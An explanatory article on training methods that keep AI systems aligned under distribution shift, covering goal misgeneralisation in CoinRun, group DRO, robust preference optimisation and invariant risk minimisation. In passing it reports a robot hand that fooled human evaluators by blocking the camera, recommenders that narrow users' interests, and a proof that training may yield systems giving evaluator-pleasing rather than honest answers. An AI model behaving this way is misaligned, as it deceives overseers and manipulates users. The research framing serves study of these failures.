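# Training methods that keep AI systems aligned when deployment differs from training

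## How a system can be aligned in training and misaligned in use

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values. Developers produce most of that behaviour by training systems on data and situations they have collected or designed. In use, a system meets other data and situations, and its good behaviour may not carry over. Ji, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in their survey *AI Alignment*, use the term *alignment properties* for what has to carry over, such as honesty and staying within the scope that an operator has authorised. A system can lose these properties and still keep its skill at a task.

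### Training in outline

Most current AI systems are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple units that pass numbers to one another. Each connection between units has an adjustable strength, called its *weight*. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts ordinary software, in which programmers write the instructions by hand, with neural networks, which learn their behaviour from examples. During training, an algorithm changes the weights whenever the output is wrong, and the *loss* is a number that measures how wrong it is. The algorithm, called *gradient descent*, repeatedly calculates which small change to each weight would reduce the loss on a batch of examples, then makes all those changes at once.

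A language model is trained in several stages. In *pretraining*, it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. *Supervised fine-tuning* continues this training on a smaller set of prompts, each paired with an answer that the developers consider good. In *reinforcement learning* (RL), the system acts in a real or simulated setting, its *environment*, and receives a score, the *reward*, instead of an example answer. The algorithm then makes high-scoring actions more likely. The system's rule for choosing actions is its *policy*.

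Nobody can write a formula for how helpful or honest a reply is, so developers ask people which of two replies is better and train a second network, the *reward model*, to predict their judgements. They then use reinforcement learning to train the AI system to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. This method is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF).

### Loss of skill and change of goal

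A *distribution* describes how often each combination of input and correct answer occurs. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, treat distribution shift as a mismatch between two *domains*, meaning the sources or conditions from which data come. In symbols:

$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{use}}(x, y)$$

Here x is an input and y is its correct answer. The left side is the distribution in the training domain, and the right side is that in the domain of use. An image classifier faces this kind of shift when it has learned chairs and bicycles from photographs and then has to recognise them in paintings. Ji and colleagues list harder cases for alignment, including inputs designed to cause failure, the presence of other agents, and tasks too complicated for human overseers to check.

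The classifier that fails on paintings has lost skill. A system that behaved well in training can also keep its skill in a new situation but use it to pursue an unintended goal, which is called *goal misgeneralisation*. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) consider this the more dangerous failure, because an incompetent agent can only cause accidents, whereas a competent one can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes. Accidents can also be grave, but the argument becomes stronger as systems become more capable, since added capability tends to reduce harm from incompetence and increase harm from pursuing the wrong goal.

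### Why a low training loss does not identify the goal

Ordinary training is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Developers would like to minimise the expected loss in the domain of use, but they have no data from it. They have n training examples, and so they minimise the average loss over those:

$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Here f is the model, x_i an input, y_i its correct answer and ℓ the loss on one example. Suppose that one model, f, follows the intended rule, and another, g, follows a *proxy goal*, one that calls for the same behaviour on all the training data. Then f(x_i) = g(x_i) for every i, so both models have the same average loss and the objective does not favour f. As long as the two rules agree on data from the same source, collecting more of it does not help, and both models will get the same score on a test set drawn from it.

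Ji and colleagues illustrate this with photographs of cows. Green grass predicts the label "cow" very well in many image collections, so a classifier can score highly by detecting grass. Grass is a *spurious feature*, meaning that it predicts the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. The match is seldom perfect in real collections. If two cows in a hundred stood on sand, a grass detector would get those two wrong, and training would push the classifier towards using the animal's shape instead. The push would be weak, because the other ninety-eight pictures dominate the average error.

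When the data leave a tie, something else has to break it. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, argue that the tie-breaker is often simplicity, and they draw on a mathematical theory of Bayesian inference, singular learning theory, to show how. Take two solutions, u and v, and compare how strongly the inference favours the region of weights around each after n examples. From the theory's main approximation, leaving out smaller terms, it follows that

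$$\log \frac{p_n(u)}{p_n(v)} \approx n\,\big[\ell_n(v) - \ell_n(u)\big] + \big[\lambda(v) - \lambda(u)\big]\log n$$

where ℓ_n is the average loss on the examples and λ measures a solution's complexity. If both fit the data equally well, the first term is zero and the simpler solution wins, by a margin that grows with n. Further data of the same kind would then entrench a simple proxy. And if the intended solution fits slightly better but is more complex, the simple one can still be ahead while n is small. The caveat is that gradient descent does not perform Bayesian inference, and the weights it finds need not be the ones that the theory favours, as Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge.

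For systems trained on human approval, an obvious candidate for the proxy is "do what makes people give a high rating." This earns the same reward as "do what people want" when the raters judge correctly, and more when they are mistaken. Ji and colleagues cite a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. It learned to place itself between the ball and the camera so that it appeared to be holding it, and the human evaluators approved.

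### The coin at the end of the level

The standard demonstration of goal misgeneralisation uses CoinRun, a simple platform game that *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced to measure how well trained agents cope with unfamiliar levels. The character starts at the far left, with a coin at the far right and obstacles, some moving, in between. Hitting an obstacle ends the level, and the agent is rewarded only for reaching the coin. A program generates the levels, so researchers can produce as many as they like and an agent cannot succeed by memorising moves.

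Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 video game levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In every training level the coin lay against the wall at the right-hand end, and the agents learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then put the coin at random accessible places in new levels. The agents still dodged enemies and obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They behaved as if their goal was "move right", which was indistinguishable from "get the coin" during training.

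The reward function was correct throughout, since it rewarded the agents only for getting the coin. This differs from *reward hacking*, in which a badly specified reward gives high scores to unwanted behaviour. The CoinRun agents scored badly on the reward they had trained on, and better reward design would not have helped them.

An agent moving right will often run into the coin by accident, which makes it easy to misjudge how badly these agents scored. *CoinRun* (2023), a later paper named after the game, trained an agent in the same way and found that it got the relocated coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent got the coin in 55.50%, and the paper suggests that the 3.63-point difference may only reflect better avoidance of monsters and lava. The trained agent did not seek out the coin and moved right past it.

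Langosco and colleagues also trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some share of the levels. A share of just 2% greatly improved the results, and larger shares helped further. This follows from the argument about averages, because "move right" and "get the coin" no longer earn the same reward in those levels, so training can favor one over the other.

The result is encouraging but limited, because the agents trained on the same kind of random levels used in the test, so the test was no longer a new situation for them. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) is more informative. Its agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and they coped with coins anywhere, including far outside the training range. A maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues had a less encouraging result. The agent was a mouse looking for cheese, which was placed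 somewhere in a region at the upper right corner. As the researchers enlarged the region, performance on fully random mazes improved, but the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. So there is no general figure for how much variety is enough.

It is also hard to predict which proxy an agent will learn. The CoinRun agents had two parts, an *actor* that chose the moves and a *critic* that estimated how much reward lay ahead. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the end wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. To test whether the actor was also heading for the wall, the researchers made the wall permeable. The actor went through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it got that far. The actor and critic had therefore learned different wrong goals from the same reward. In another maze, agents trained to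 go to a yellow diagonal line then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and they chose the gem 89% of the time. It is hard to call that choice an error, because nothing in training had settled whether the goal was defined by colour or shape.

An agent can learn a proxy that matches the intended goal only imperfectly. In a fourth game, the agent collected keys to open chests and earned a reward for each chest it opened. Chests outnumbered keys two to one in training. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent made detours to collect every key before it opened the last chests, although half the keys were useless. Langosco and colleagues suggest that keys became a proxy because the agent came across them more often than it earned rewards, which made keys easier to learn from.

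The researchers also offer a formal test for telling a changed goal from a lost skill. It compares how likely an agent's path is to have come from a policy directed at some goal or from a *device*, a fixed rule for reacting to whatever is in front of it. On a small grid, paths leading efficiently to the place where the goal used to be received a probability of 0.9999 of coming from a goal-directed agent. Paths from a policy that had memorised one route and wandered at random when it started elsewhere received 0.0674. The researchers concede that the test is infeasible in large environments, because it requires a list of all possible goals with a probability for each. With language models, researchers have to judge whether a goal has changed or a skill has been lost from behaviour in well-chosen situations.

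### Shifts that the system itself causes

In CoinRun the experimenters moved the coin, but a system in use can also change its own later data. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Their main example is a recommender, a program that selects news articles. Its developers measure how accurately it predicts what users will click. Higher accuracy counts as success whether the predictions have improved or the users have become easier to predict, which can happen, for instance, when readers with varied tastes leave or when repeated exposure narrows the interests of those who stay.

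Auto-induced shift can be harmless or even the purpose of a system. A device that warns drivers of an imminent collision is meant to make its own predictions false by helping drivers avoid the crash. Snow that causes errors in a crash predictor trained in summer is also a shift, but it is not auto-induced, because the predictor did not cause it.

To study the harmful kind, Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with several types of user. Showing a user an article raised that type's interest in the topic, and users came back more or less often depending on how much they liked the top article. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of user within a few hundred steps. Because these effects were built into the simulation, the collapse alone proves little. The more informative test compared the same recommender trained with ordinary gradient descent and with *population-based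 training* added, which runs many learners side by side and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Accuracy rose faster with this addition, but the users' interests also drifted faster and further. The drift exceeded that of the ordinary recommenders only among learners with an accuracy above 60%, so a learner had to predict fairly well to exploit the changes in its audience.

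This happens because the procedures reward different things. Ordinary gradient descent, as set up here, improves the current prediction without accounting for how the recommendation affects tomorrow's audience. Selection among whole learners favours those that have done well over a stretch of time, including those whose earlier recommendations made the audience more predictable. The developers used the same metric in both cases. Krueger and colleagues tried to fix this by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that none would benefit from its own earlier influence. This worked in two very simple test problems but failed in the news simulation. These toy models show that the mechanism can operate, but not how large its effect is in any real service.

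### Two families of methods

Ji and colleagues divide the training methods against these failures into two families. *Algorithmic interventions* change the optimisation process. Some minimise the loss on the worst-served group instead of the average loss, some penalise reliance on features whose link to the answer varies between domains, and some move the weights to a different region of the loss landscape (the loss as a function of the weights). Work on *emergent misalignment*, the broad bad behaviour that can result from fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, has since added ways to control what systems learn from harmful data. *Data-distribution interventions* change the training data. They add hostile inputs, other agents or new kinds of task, or they let an adversary pick situations in which the system falls furthest short of the best achievable return.

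The two families overlap, and several methods belong to both. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) observes that the proxy for the true objective during learning consists of a loss function and a data distribution, and that a change to one can often be rewritten as a change to the other. For instance, doubling an example's weight in the average has the same effect on the ERM objective as including the example twice. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues count even RLHF, along with most other current alignment techniques, as a way of shaping the data distribution. The division is therefore most useful as a guide to where a developer intervenes.

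### What no training method can guarantee

Both families face the same limit. *Out of Distribution Generalization in Machine Learning* (2021) calls the problem unsolvable without assumptions about the task, because for any input that did not occur in training, two possible worlds could produce exactly the same training data but require opposite answers to that input. The training method would produce the same model in both worlds, and that model would have to be wrong in one of them.

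A system can fail in use even if some features keep the same relation to the answer in every domain. *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2021) proves this for linear classification, the task of separating two classes with a straight boundary. If those stable features separate the classes cleanly in training, and nothing ensures that their values in use will overlap with the values seen in training, every deterministic algorithm fails in the worst case. This is because many boundaries fit the training points, and new points can fall where those boundaries disagree.

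In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) present a related result about honesty. They consider developers who can check only some of a system's answers. For example, a weather program might have to say whether the sun was shining when no instrument recorded it. The developers want a system that reports its own best estimate, but training may instead produce one that gives whatever answer the evaluators would accept. Friedl and colleagues prove that no training strategy based on feedback that depends only on the system's behaviour is certain to produce the honest system, even if all the feedback in training is correct. The theorem does not show that the dishonest outcome is likely, and it does not rule out strategies that examine a system's internal workings or rely on what networks tend to learn.

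Every method therefore depends on some assumption about how training relates to use. According to the 2021 work on out-of-distribution generalisation, a useful assumption must hold at least approximately in real problems and be strong enough for an algorithm to benefit from it. These requirements are in tension. Assuming that the deployed system will meet only situations like those in training would make ordinary ERM sufficient, but this is usually false. The assumption that the system may meet anything is safe, but too weak to help an algorithm.

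## Training for the worst-served group instead of the average

Rare examples, such as the cows on sand, have little influence on an average loss. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) replaces the average with the worst case over a set of distributions that the system might meet in use:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

Here θ is the model's parameters (its connection weights), Q is one possible distribution, and 𝒬 is the whole set of them, called the *uncertainty set*. The inner maximum selects the distribution on which the current model does worst, and the outer minimum selects the parameters that make that worst case as good as possible.

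Much depends on the set. If it contains only the training distribution, the objective is ERM again. A set containing every distribution within some distance of the training data covers many shifts, but its worst member may be something that never happens, and the model then gives up accuracy to guard against it. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, therefore used a narrower set. In their *group DRO*, developers divide the training data into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and the set contains every mixture of those groups in any proportions. The loss on a mixture is a weighted average of the group losses, so it cannot exceed the largest of them, and the objective becomes

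$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P_g}\big[\ell(\theta; x, y)\big]$$

where P_g is the distribution of group g.

Suppose one group makes up 95% of the data and another makes up 5%. Predictor A has a loss of 0.1 on the large group and 2.0 on the small one, while predictor B has a loss of 0.3 on both. ERM selects A because its average loss is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 2.0 = 0.195, compared with 0.3 for B. Group DRO selects B because its worst-group loss is 0.3, compared with 2.0 for A. If the proportions stay the same in deployment, choosing B raises the average loss by 0.105. In return, it protects against growth in the small group, since B has the lower average loss once that group exceeds about 10.5% of cases.

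### One update, step by step

An algorithm could simply train on whichever group currently has the highest loss, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier method of this kind unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group. The weights add up to one and change gradually. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a group g and an example from it, and compute the loss ℓ on that example.
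2. Multiply the group's weight by exp(η_q ℓ), where η_q is a step size. A high loss raises the weight a lot, a low loss only slightly.
3. Divide all the group weights by their sum, so that they add up to one again.
4. Change the parameters by gradient descent, with the step scaled by the group's new weight: θ ← θ − η_θ q_g ∇ℓ.

For predictor A, with both group weights starting at 0.5 and η_q = 0.5, the small group's weight rises to 0.72 after one draw from each group and to 0.87 after two, if the losses have not changed. In practice the losses do change, because the parameter updates now mostly serve the small group. Once the losses are equal, the weights stop shifting. Training this way takes less than 5% longer than ordinary gradient descent.

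### Networks that fit every training example

Sagawa and colleagues tested the method on three classification tasks, each with a known spurious feature. In Waterbirds, they pasted bird photographs onto backgrounds so that waterbirds mostly appeared over water and landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the model had to recognise blond hair, and blond men were rare. In MultiNLI, the model had to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and words such as "never" usually signalled a contradiction. Each combination of answer and spurious feature formed a group. The table gives the test accuracy on the worst group, in per cent.

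| Dataset | ERM, full training | Group DRO, full training | ERM, stopped early | Group DRO, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 60.0 | 76.9 | 6.7 | 86.0 |
| CelebA | 41.1 | 41.1 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| MultiNLI | 65.7 | 66.4 | 66.0 | 77.7 |

After full training, group DRO did no better than ERM on CelebA and hardly better on MultiNLI. The networks were *overparameterised*, with enough parameters to fit practically every training example. When the loss on every example is close to zero, the worst group's loss is close to zero too, so the two objectives barely differ. The networks did badly on the small groups only when tested on new examples, which neither objective measures.

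Stopping training early prevents a perfect fit, and so does *regularisation*, such as a strong penalty on large parameters. The model then has to make errors on some training examples. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, ERM's errors fell in the small groups, and its accuracy on the worst group's training examples was only 35.7%, compared with 97.5% for group DRO. Worst-group test accuracy was 21.3% for ERM and 84.6% for group DRO. The penalty did not help on MultiNLI, where only early stopping worked. With early stopping, average test accuracy fell by only about one to three percentage points.

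A simpler method gives each group a fixed weight inversely proportional to its size. In a comparison with broader tuning, this came close to group DRO on Waterbirds (88.0% against 91.4%) but reached only 64.8% on MultiNLI, below ERM's 66.4% and far below group DRO's 77.7%. A group's size is a poor guide to its difficulty, whereas group DRO adjusts its weights according to each group's loss. Sagawa and colleagues also prove that when the loss has several local minima, as it does for neural networks, there may be no fixed weights for which training minimizes the worst group's loss.

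These results showed that the objective can stop a model from relying on a spurious feature that its developers have already identified. However, the test data contained the same groups as the training data, only in different proportions, and the models were classifiers with a single right answer for each input.

### Preferences that differ between people

Language-model alignment raises a further difficulty, because people can disagree about which reply is right. Much of the work here builds on *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies without a separate reward model. For a prompt x with a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, DPO computes a margin

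$$m = \beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right]$$

and minimises −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The model in training is π_θ, the model before this training is π_ref, and β is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. Standard DPO averages it over all pairs, so a majority's preferences dominate.

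In *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) minimise the loss of the group with the highest loss, updating the group weights in almost the same way as group DRO. Their groups were survey respondents from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, the most popular answer was the preferred reply and a random other answer was the rejected one. They fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a small open model, with a squared loss in place of the logarithmic one. Over five runs, the worst-served country had a lower loss and higher accuracy than under the non-robust version, and the gap between countries narrowed. The group weights rose for two countries where the model had already done badly before preference training.

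In this experiment the prompt named the country, so the model could learn a different answer for each. A deployed system that does not know which group a user belongs to has to give everyone the same answer, and a worst-case objective then produces a compromise. The test covered only countries in the training data. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers little advantage when groups are balanced and about equally hard to learn, and that it can reduce average performance. They propose combining the average and worst-case objectives with an adjustable balance between them, but leave open how to set that balance.

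### Groups that the training procedure finds

Records of who gave which judgement are often missing, and a prompt does not come with a label for the spurious feature it contains. Zheng, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Generalization of Alignment with Human Preferences through Group Invariant Learning*, let the training procedure form the groups. They worked with RLHF and added a small classifier to the critic, the network that estimates future reward. The classifier sorts replies into two groups so as to make the difference in average return as large as possible. The policy then learns to maximise

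$$\mathbb{E}[\text{return}] - \beta_{\text{policy}}\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1, R_2)$$

where R_1 and R_2 are the groups' average returns and β_policy sets the strength of the penalty. The two steps alternate throughout training. This penalises differences instead of optimising the worst group directly, much as risk extrapolation does in supervised learning. A drawback is that the variance also shrinks if the easier group gets worse, and only the first term counts against that.

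RLHF usually penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model, as measured by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between their distributions of replies. Zheng and colleagues made this penalty stronger for replies that probably belonged to the high-return group and weaker for the others, so the policy was freer to change where it was doing badly.

The experiments used Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, trained on dialogue and on summaries of Reddit posts. GPT-4 was the main judge, and human ratings broadly agreed with it. On prompts about harmful topics, GPT-4 preferred the new method's replies to those of ordinary RLHF with a KL penalty in 40.4% of cases, preferred the RLHF replies in 25.9%, and rated the rest as ties. Without the group component, the figures were 31.1% and 30.1%, so that component accounts for almost all of the lead. The new method and DPO were about even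 on these prompts (29.6% to 29.5%).

To test their method under distribution shift, Zheng and colleagues used harmful prompts from another dataset and had the models summarise news articles instead of Reddit posts. The most striking change was in summarisation, where the method lost 32.2% of comparisons against RLHF without a KL penalty on Reddit posts but 12.8% on news. That baseline is weak, since the researchers report that training without the penalty becomes unstable on the dialogue data. Against DPO and the supervised starting model, the method's win rate was slightly lower on news than on Reddit posts. The experiment supports a gain over ordinary RLHF on related data, but gives much weaker evidence of a general advantage under shift.

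*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also forms groups during training, sorting prompts into bins by their current difficulty and applying group DRO to the bins. The method is meant to improve reasoning, but the same grouping could in principle help train for an alignment property if the reward measured one.

### Robust preference training without groups

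Another approach dispenses with groups altogether and protects against any distribution near the training data. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, developed two versions for DPO. In the first, the uncertainty set contains distributions within a certain KL divergence of the training data. The practical algorithm gives example i a weight proportional to

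$$\exp\big((\ell_i - \bar{\ell})/\tau\big)$$

where ℓ_i is its loss, ℓ̄ the average loss and τ a temperature. At τ = 1, an example with a loss of 2.0 has 6.7 times the weight of one with a loss of 0.1. Lower temperatures concentrate training on fewer and fewer examples. The second version uses the *Wasserstein distance*, which measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another. In practice it adds a penalty on how sharply the loss changes when an example changes slightly.

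The clearest test of shift used GPT-2, an early language model. Xu and colleagues trained it on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then gradually shifted the evaluation preferences towards anger. DPO did best near the training mixture and got worse as the mixture changed, while both robust versions stayed steady. The researchers also trained Llama models with up to 8 billion parameters and tested them on general benchmarks. The KL version raised the 8-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 0.62 to 0.75, but lowered its score for multistep reasoning over stories from 0.44 to 0.36. These benchmarks mostly measure skill, so they provide little evidence about whether a model would, for instance, stay honest in a new situation.

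Robust methods may also need more data. In the simplified setting that Xu and colleagues analyse, the proven bound on the error of the learned parameters shrinks as n^(−1/4) for the robust methods and n^(−1/2) for DPO, where n is the number of training examples. Halving the bound therefore takes sixteen times as many examples for the robust methods and four times as many for DPO. The researchers do not know whether a better analysis would close the gap.

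*TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) combines three kinds of uncertainty: the mixture of groups may change, the prompts within a group may change, and some preference labels may be flipped. The algorithm first shifts each prompt's numerical representation in the direction that raises the loss, then updates the group weights, then updates the model. Jian and Yang automatically clustered similar prompts and replies into six groups and tested small models on an emotion dataset.

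In their experiments, group weighting alone barely changed the worst-group score, even when they changed the group proportions, which is the shift it should handle. With a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, DPO scored 76.15% on the worst group and group weighting alone scored 76.76%. With a Llama model of 1 billion parameters, the figures were 83.44% and 83.39%. The full method reached 81.65% with Qwen, but perturbing the prompts alone already gave 80.43%. Group weighting may have helped so little because clusters of similar text do not match the differences in preference or difficulty that make weighting useful. Group DRO did so well on Waterbirds because the groups there isolated the spurious feature.

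### When the worst case is too pessimistic

RLHF can also cause its own distribution shift. The reward model was trained on replies from an earlier version of the system, but as training changes the policy, it scores replies that differ from those. Its scores can keep rising while the real quality falls, which is called *reward over-optimisation*. A DRO approach treats the reward model as uncertain and trains the policy to perform well under the worst plausible rewards.

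Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, argue that this is too cautious. For a single prompt, let r_i be the estimated reward of reply i, π_i its probability and δ the total amount by which the rewards may be wrong. Standard DRO then maximises

$$\sum_i \pi_i r_i - \delta \max_i \pi_i$$

The second term penalises concentration on any one reply, whatever its rank. If two replies have estimated rewards of 2 and 1, and δ = 2, the best policy gives each a probability of one half, so the estimated ranking makes no difference. Wang and colleagues instead minimise the worst-case *regret*, which is the gap between a policy and the best policy under the same rewards. In this example, their objective gives the first reply a probability of three quarters.

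They compared the methods on a Qwen model of 0.5 billion parameters, with a separate, stronger reward model, rather than people, as the judge. The peak improvement over the initial policy was 1.43 for the regret version, 1.20 for proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard RL algorithm, and 0.79 for standard DRO. Standard DRO therefore did worse than PPO, which does not train for robustness. The researchers also used the stronger reward model to calibrate the uncertainty set and tune other settings, which developers could not do if their best reward model were the one they train on.

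### Hard groups and wrong labels

An example can have a high loss because it is rare and important or because its label is wrong, and DRO gives it more weight in either case. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) applied DRO to large real datasets, found that it performed poorly and unstably, and identified outliers as one direct cause. According to *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024), their remedy filters out the worst-fitting examples at each update and applies the worst-case objective to the rest.

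They report better performance and stability, but the filter cannot distinguish erroneous examples from examples of a minority group. In the example with predictors A and B, discarding the 5% of examples with the highest loss under A would remove the small group that DRO is supposed to protect. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) adds that the algorithm has no formal convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

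Jian and Yang instead limit the damage by capping the model's confidence. If a share ρ of the labels may be wrong, with ρ below one half, the loss on a pair is lowest at a margin of log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is about 2.9 for ρ = 0.05. In ordinary DPO, the loss keeps falling as the margin grows. To test the cap, they swapped the preferred and rejected replies in some training pairs. A method designed for random label errors did best when the swaps were random. When an attacker swapped the pairs with the clearest preferences, the cap helped most at high rates of corruption.

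Training for the worst-served group doesn't correct errors that all raters share. For example, developers might reasonably want to protect conversations in which an honest reply displeases people. If raters rewarded the pleasing reply in most of those conversations, giving them more weight would train the model more strongly to please.

### Unknown groups and absent situations

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example and can overfit small groups (Nguyen, 2022, *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*). One alternative is to infer the groups from a first model's errors. *Just Train Twice* (2021) trains an ordinary model with regularisation, identifies the examples it gets wrong, and gives those more weight when training a second model. A model that relies on grass to recognise cows, for instance, should misclassify cows on sand, so those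 images would get more weight. Developers then need group labels on at most a small validation set.

This works only if the first model's errors help identify the minority group. *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) notes that the method can fail if the first model overfits the training data, for much the same reason that unregularised group DRO fails: once the model fits every example, no errors remain to identify the minority. For human preferences, *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) uses separate reward models for subpopulations to train for the worst-served group. In a small test with one preference for positive text and another for brevity, the resulting model satisfied both.

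Group inference cannot find a group that has no examples in the training data. When every CoinRun training level had the coin at the right-hand wall, for instance, no grouping of those levels could have separated "get the coin" from "move right". The KL version of robust DPO has the same limit, because it only reweights existing examples. Wasserstein methods can move beyond the observed examples, but only by a chosen distance. Jian and Yang's test of changed prompts replaced words with synonyms, which is a much smaller change than a language model faces when it moves from answering questions to operating software.

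## Penalties that favour features stable across domains

Group DRO protects a model against new mixtures of its training groups, but data from several domains also contain evidence about which features to trust. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of cow photographs from two countries. In one country 80% of the cows stand on green pasture, and in the other 90% do. Grass predicts "cow" well in both, but the strength of the link varies, whereas the animal's shape is equally informative in each. The variation suggests that grass is a spurious feature. Developers usually pool and shuffle such data, which destroys this evidence. *Invariant risk minimisation* (IRM) and *risk extrapolation* keep the domains separate and penalise a model for relying on relationships that differ between them.

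### One classifier for every domain

In a small numerical example by Arjovsky and colleagues, the task is to predict a quantity Y from one of its causes, X₁, and one of its effects, X₂:

$$X_1 = N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad Y = X_1 + N(0,\sigma^2), \qquad X_2 = Y + N(0,1)$$

Here N(0, v) is random noise with mean zero and variance v, and σ² differs between domains. A least-squares fit to both inputs gives X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1), which is 0.91 when σ² is 10 and 0.95 when it is 20. A fit to X₁ alone gives X₁ a weight of 1 in every domain. If X₂ were always a million in a new domain, regardless of Y, a predictor that used X₂ would make enormous errors, while one that used only X₁ would work as before.

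ERM on the pooled data and worst-case training both rely heavily on X₂. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, the worst-case solution is also a stationary point of a weighted average of the domain losses, where gradient descent on that average would stop. In this example, every such average leads to a large weight on X₂.

IRM splits the predictor into a representation Φ, which turns an input into features, and a classifier w, which turns those features into an answer. Let R_e be the *risk* in domain e, meaning the average loss there. IRM then requires a single w to be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every training domain:

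$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \sum_{e} R_e(w\circ\Phi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad w \in \arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

For common losses such as squared error, this condition means that examples with the same features have the same expected answer in every domain. Grass fails the condition because a grassy picture is more likely to show a cow in one country than in the other. A representation that discards everything could meet the condition, but it would predict badly, which would raise the sum of risks.

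The problem has two levels: to check a single candidate for Φ, an algorithm has to solve another optimisation problem inside each domain. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore proposed a practical version, IRMv1, in which Φ produces the whole prediction and the classifier is just multiplication by 1:

$$\min_{\Phi}\ \sum_{e}\Big[R_e(\Phi) + \lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w\,|\,w=1}\,R_e(w\cdot\Phi)\big\|^2\Big]$$

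The gradient in the second term measures whether multiplying every prediction by slightly more or less than 1 would reduce the risk in domain e. If it would, 1 is not the best classifier for that domain, and the term penalizes the model. The constant λ sets the strength of the penalty.

A simplified problem from *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) makes the penalty's effect easy to calculate. The task is to predict an answer of +1 or −1. Colour matches the answer in 90% of cases in one domain and 80% in the other, while shape matches it in 75% of cases in both. The loss is half the squared error. If a predictor uses only colour, its best outputs on the pooled data are 0.7 and −0.7. These are too small in magnitude for the first domain, where 0.8 would be best, and too large for the second, where 0.6 would be. The gradients of the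 loss with respect to the output's scale are therefore −0.07 and 0.07. A predictor that outputs 0.5 or −0.5 according to shape needs no rescaling in either domain, so both its gradients are zero. Its summed risk is higher, at 0.75 against 0.51, so the penalty weight λ has to exceed about 24 before it achieves a lower IRMv1 objective than the colour predictor.

### Extrapolating from differences in risk

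The penalty in risk extrapolation depends only on how much the risk differs between domains. ERM and worst-case training do not penalise such differences directly. Suppose that a predictor using a spurious feature has risks of 0.10 and 0.28 in two training domains, while a stable predictor has a risk of 0.30 in both. The spurious predictor has the lower average and worst-case risk, but its risk nearly triples from the first domain to the second and could rise further in a third.

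Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, assume that future shifts may resemble those between the training domains but be larger. The minimax form of their method gives each domain a weight λ_e. The weights add up to one, and none may fall below a chosen minimum, λ_min:

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e \lambda_e = 1\\ \lambda_e \ge \lambda_{\min}}} \sum_{e=1}^{m} \lambda_e R_e(\theta) = (1 - m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(\theta) + \lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^{m} R_e(\theta)$$

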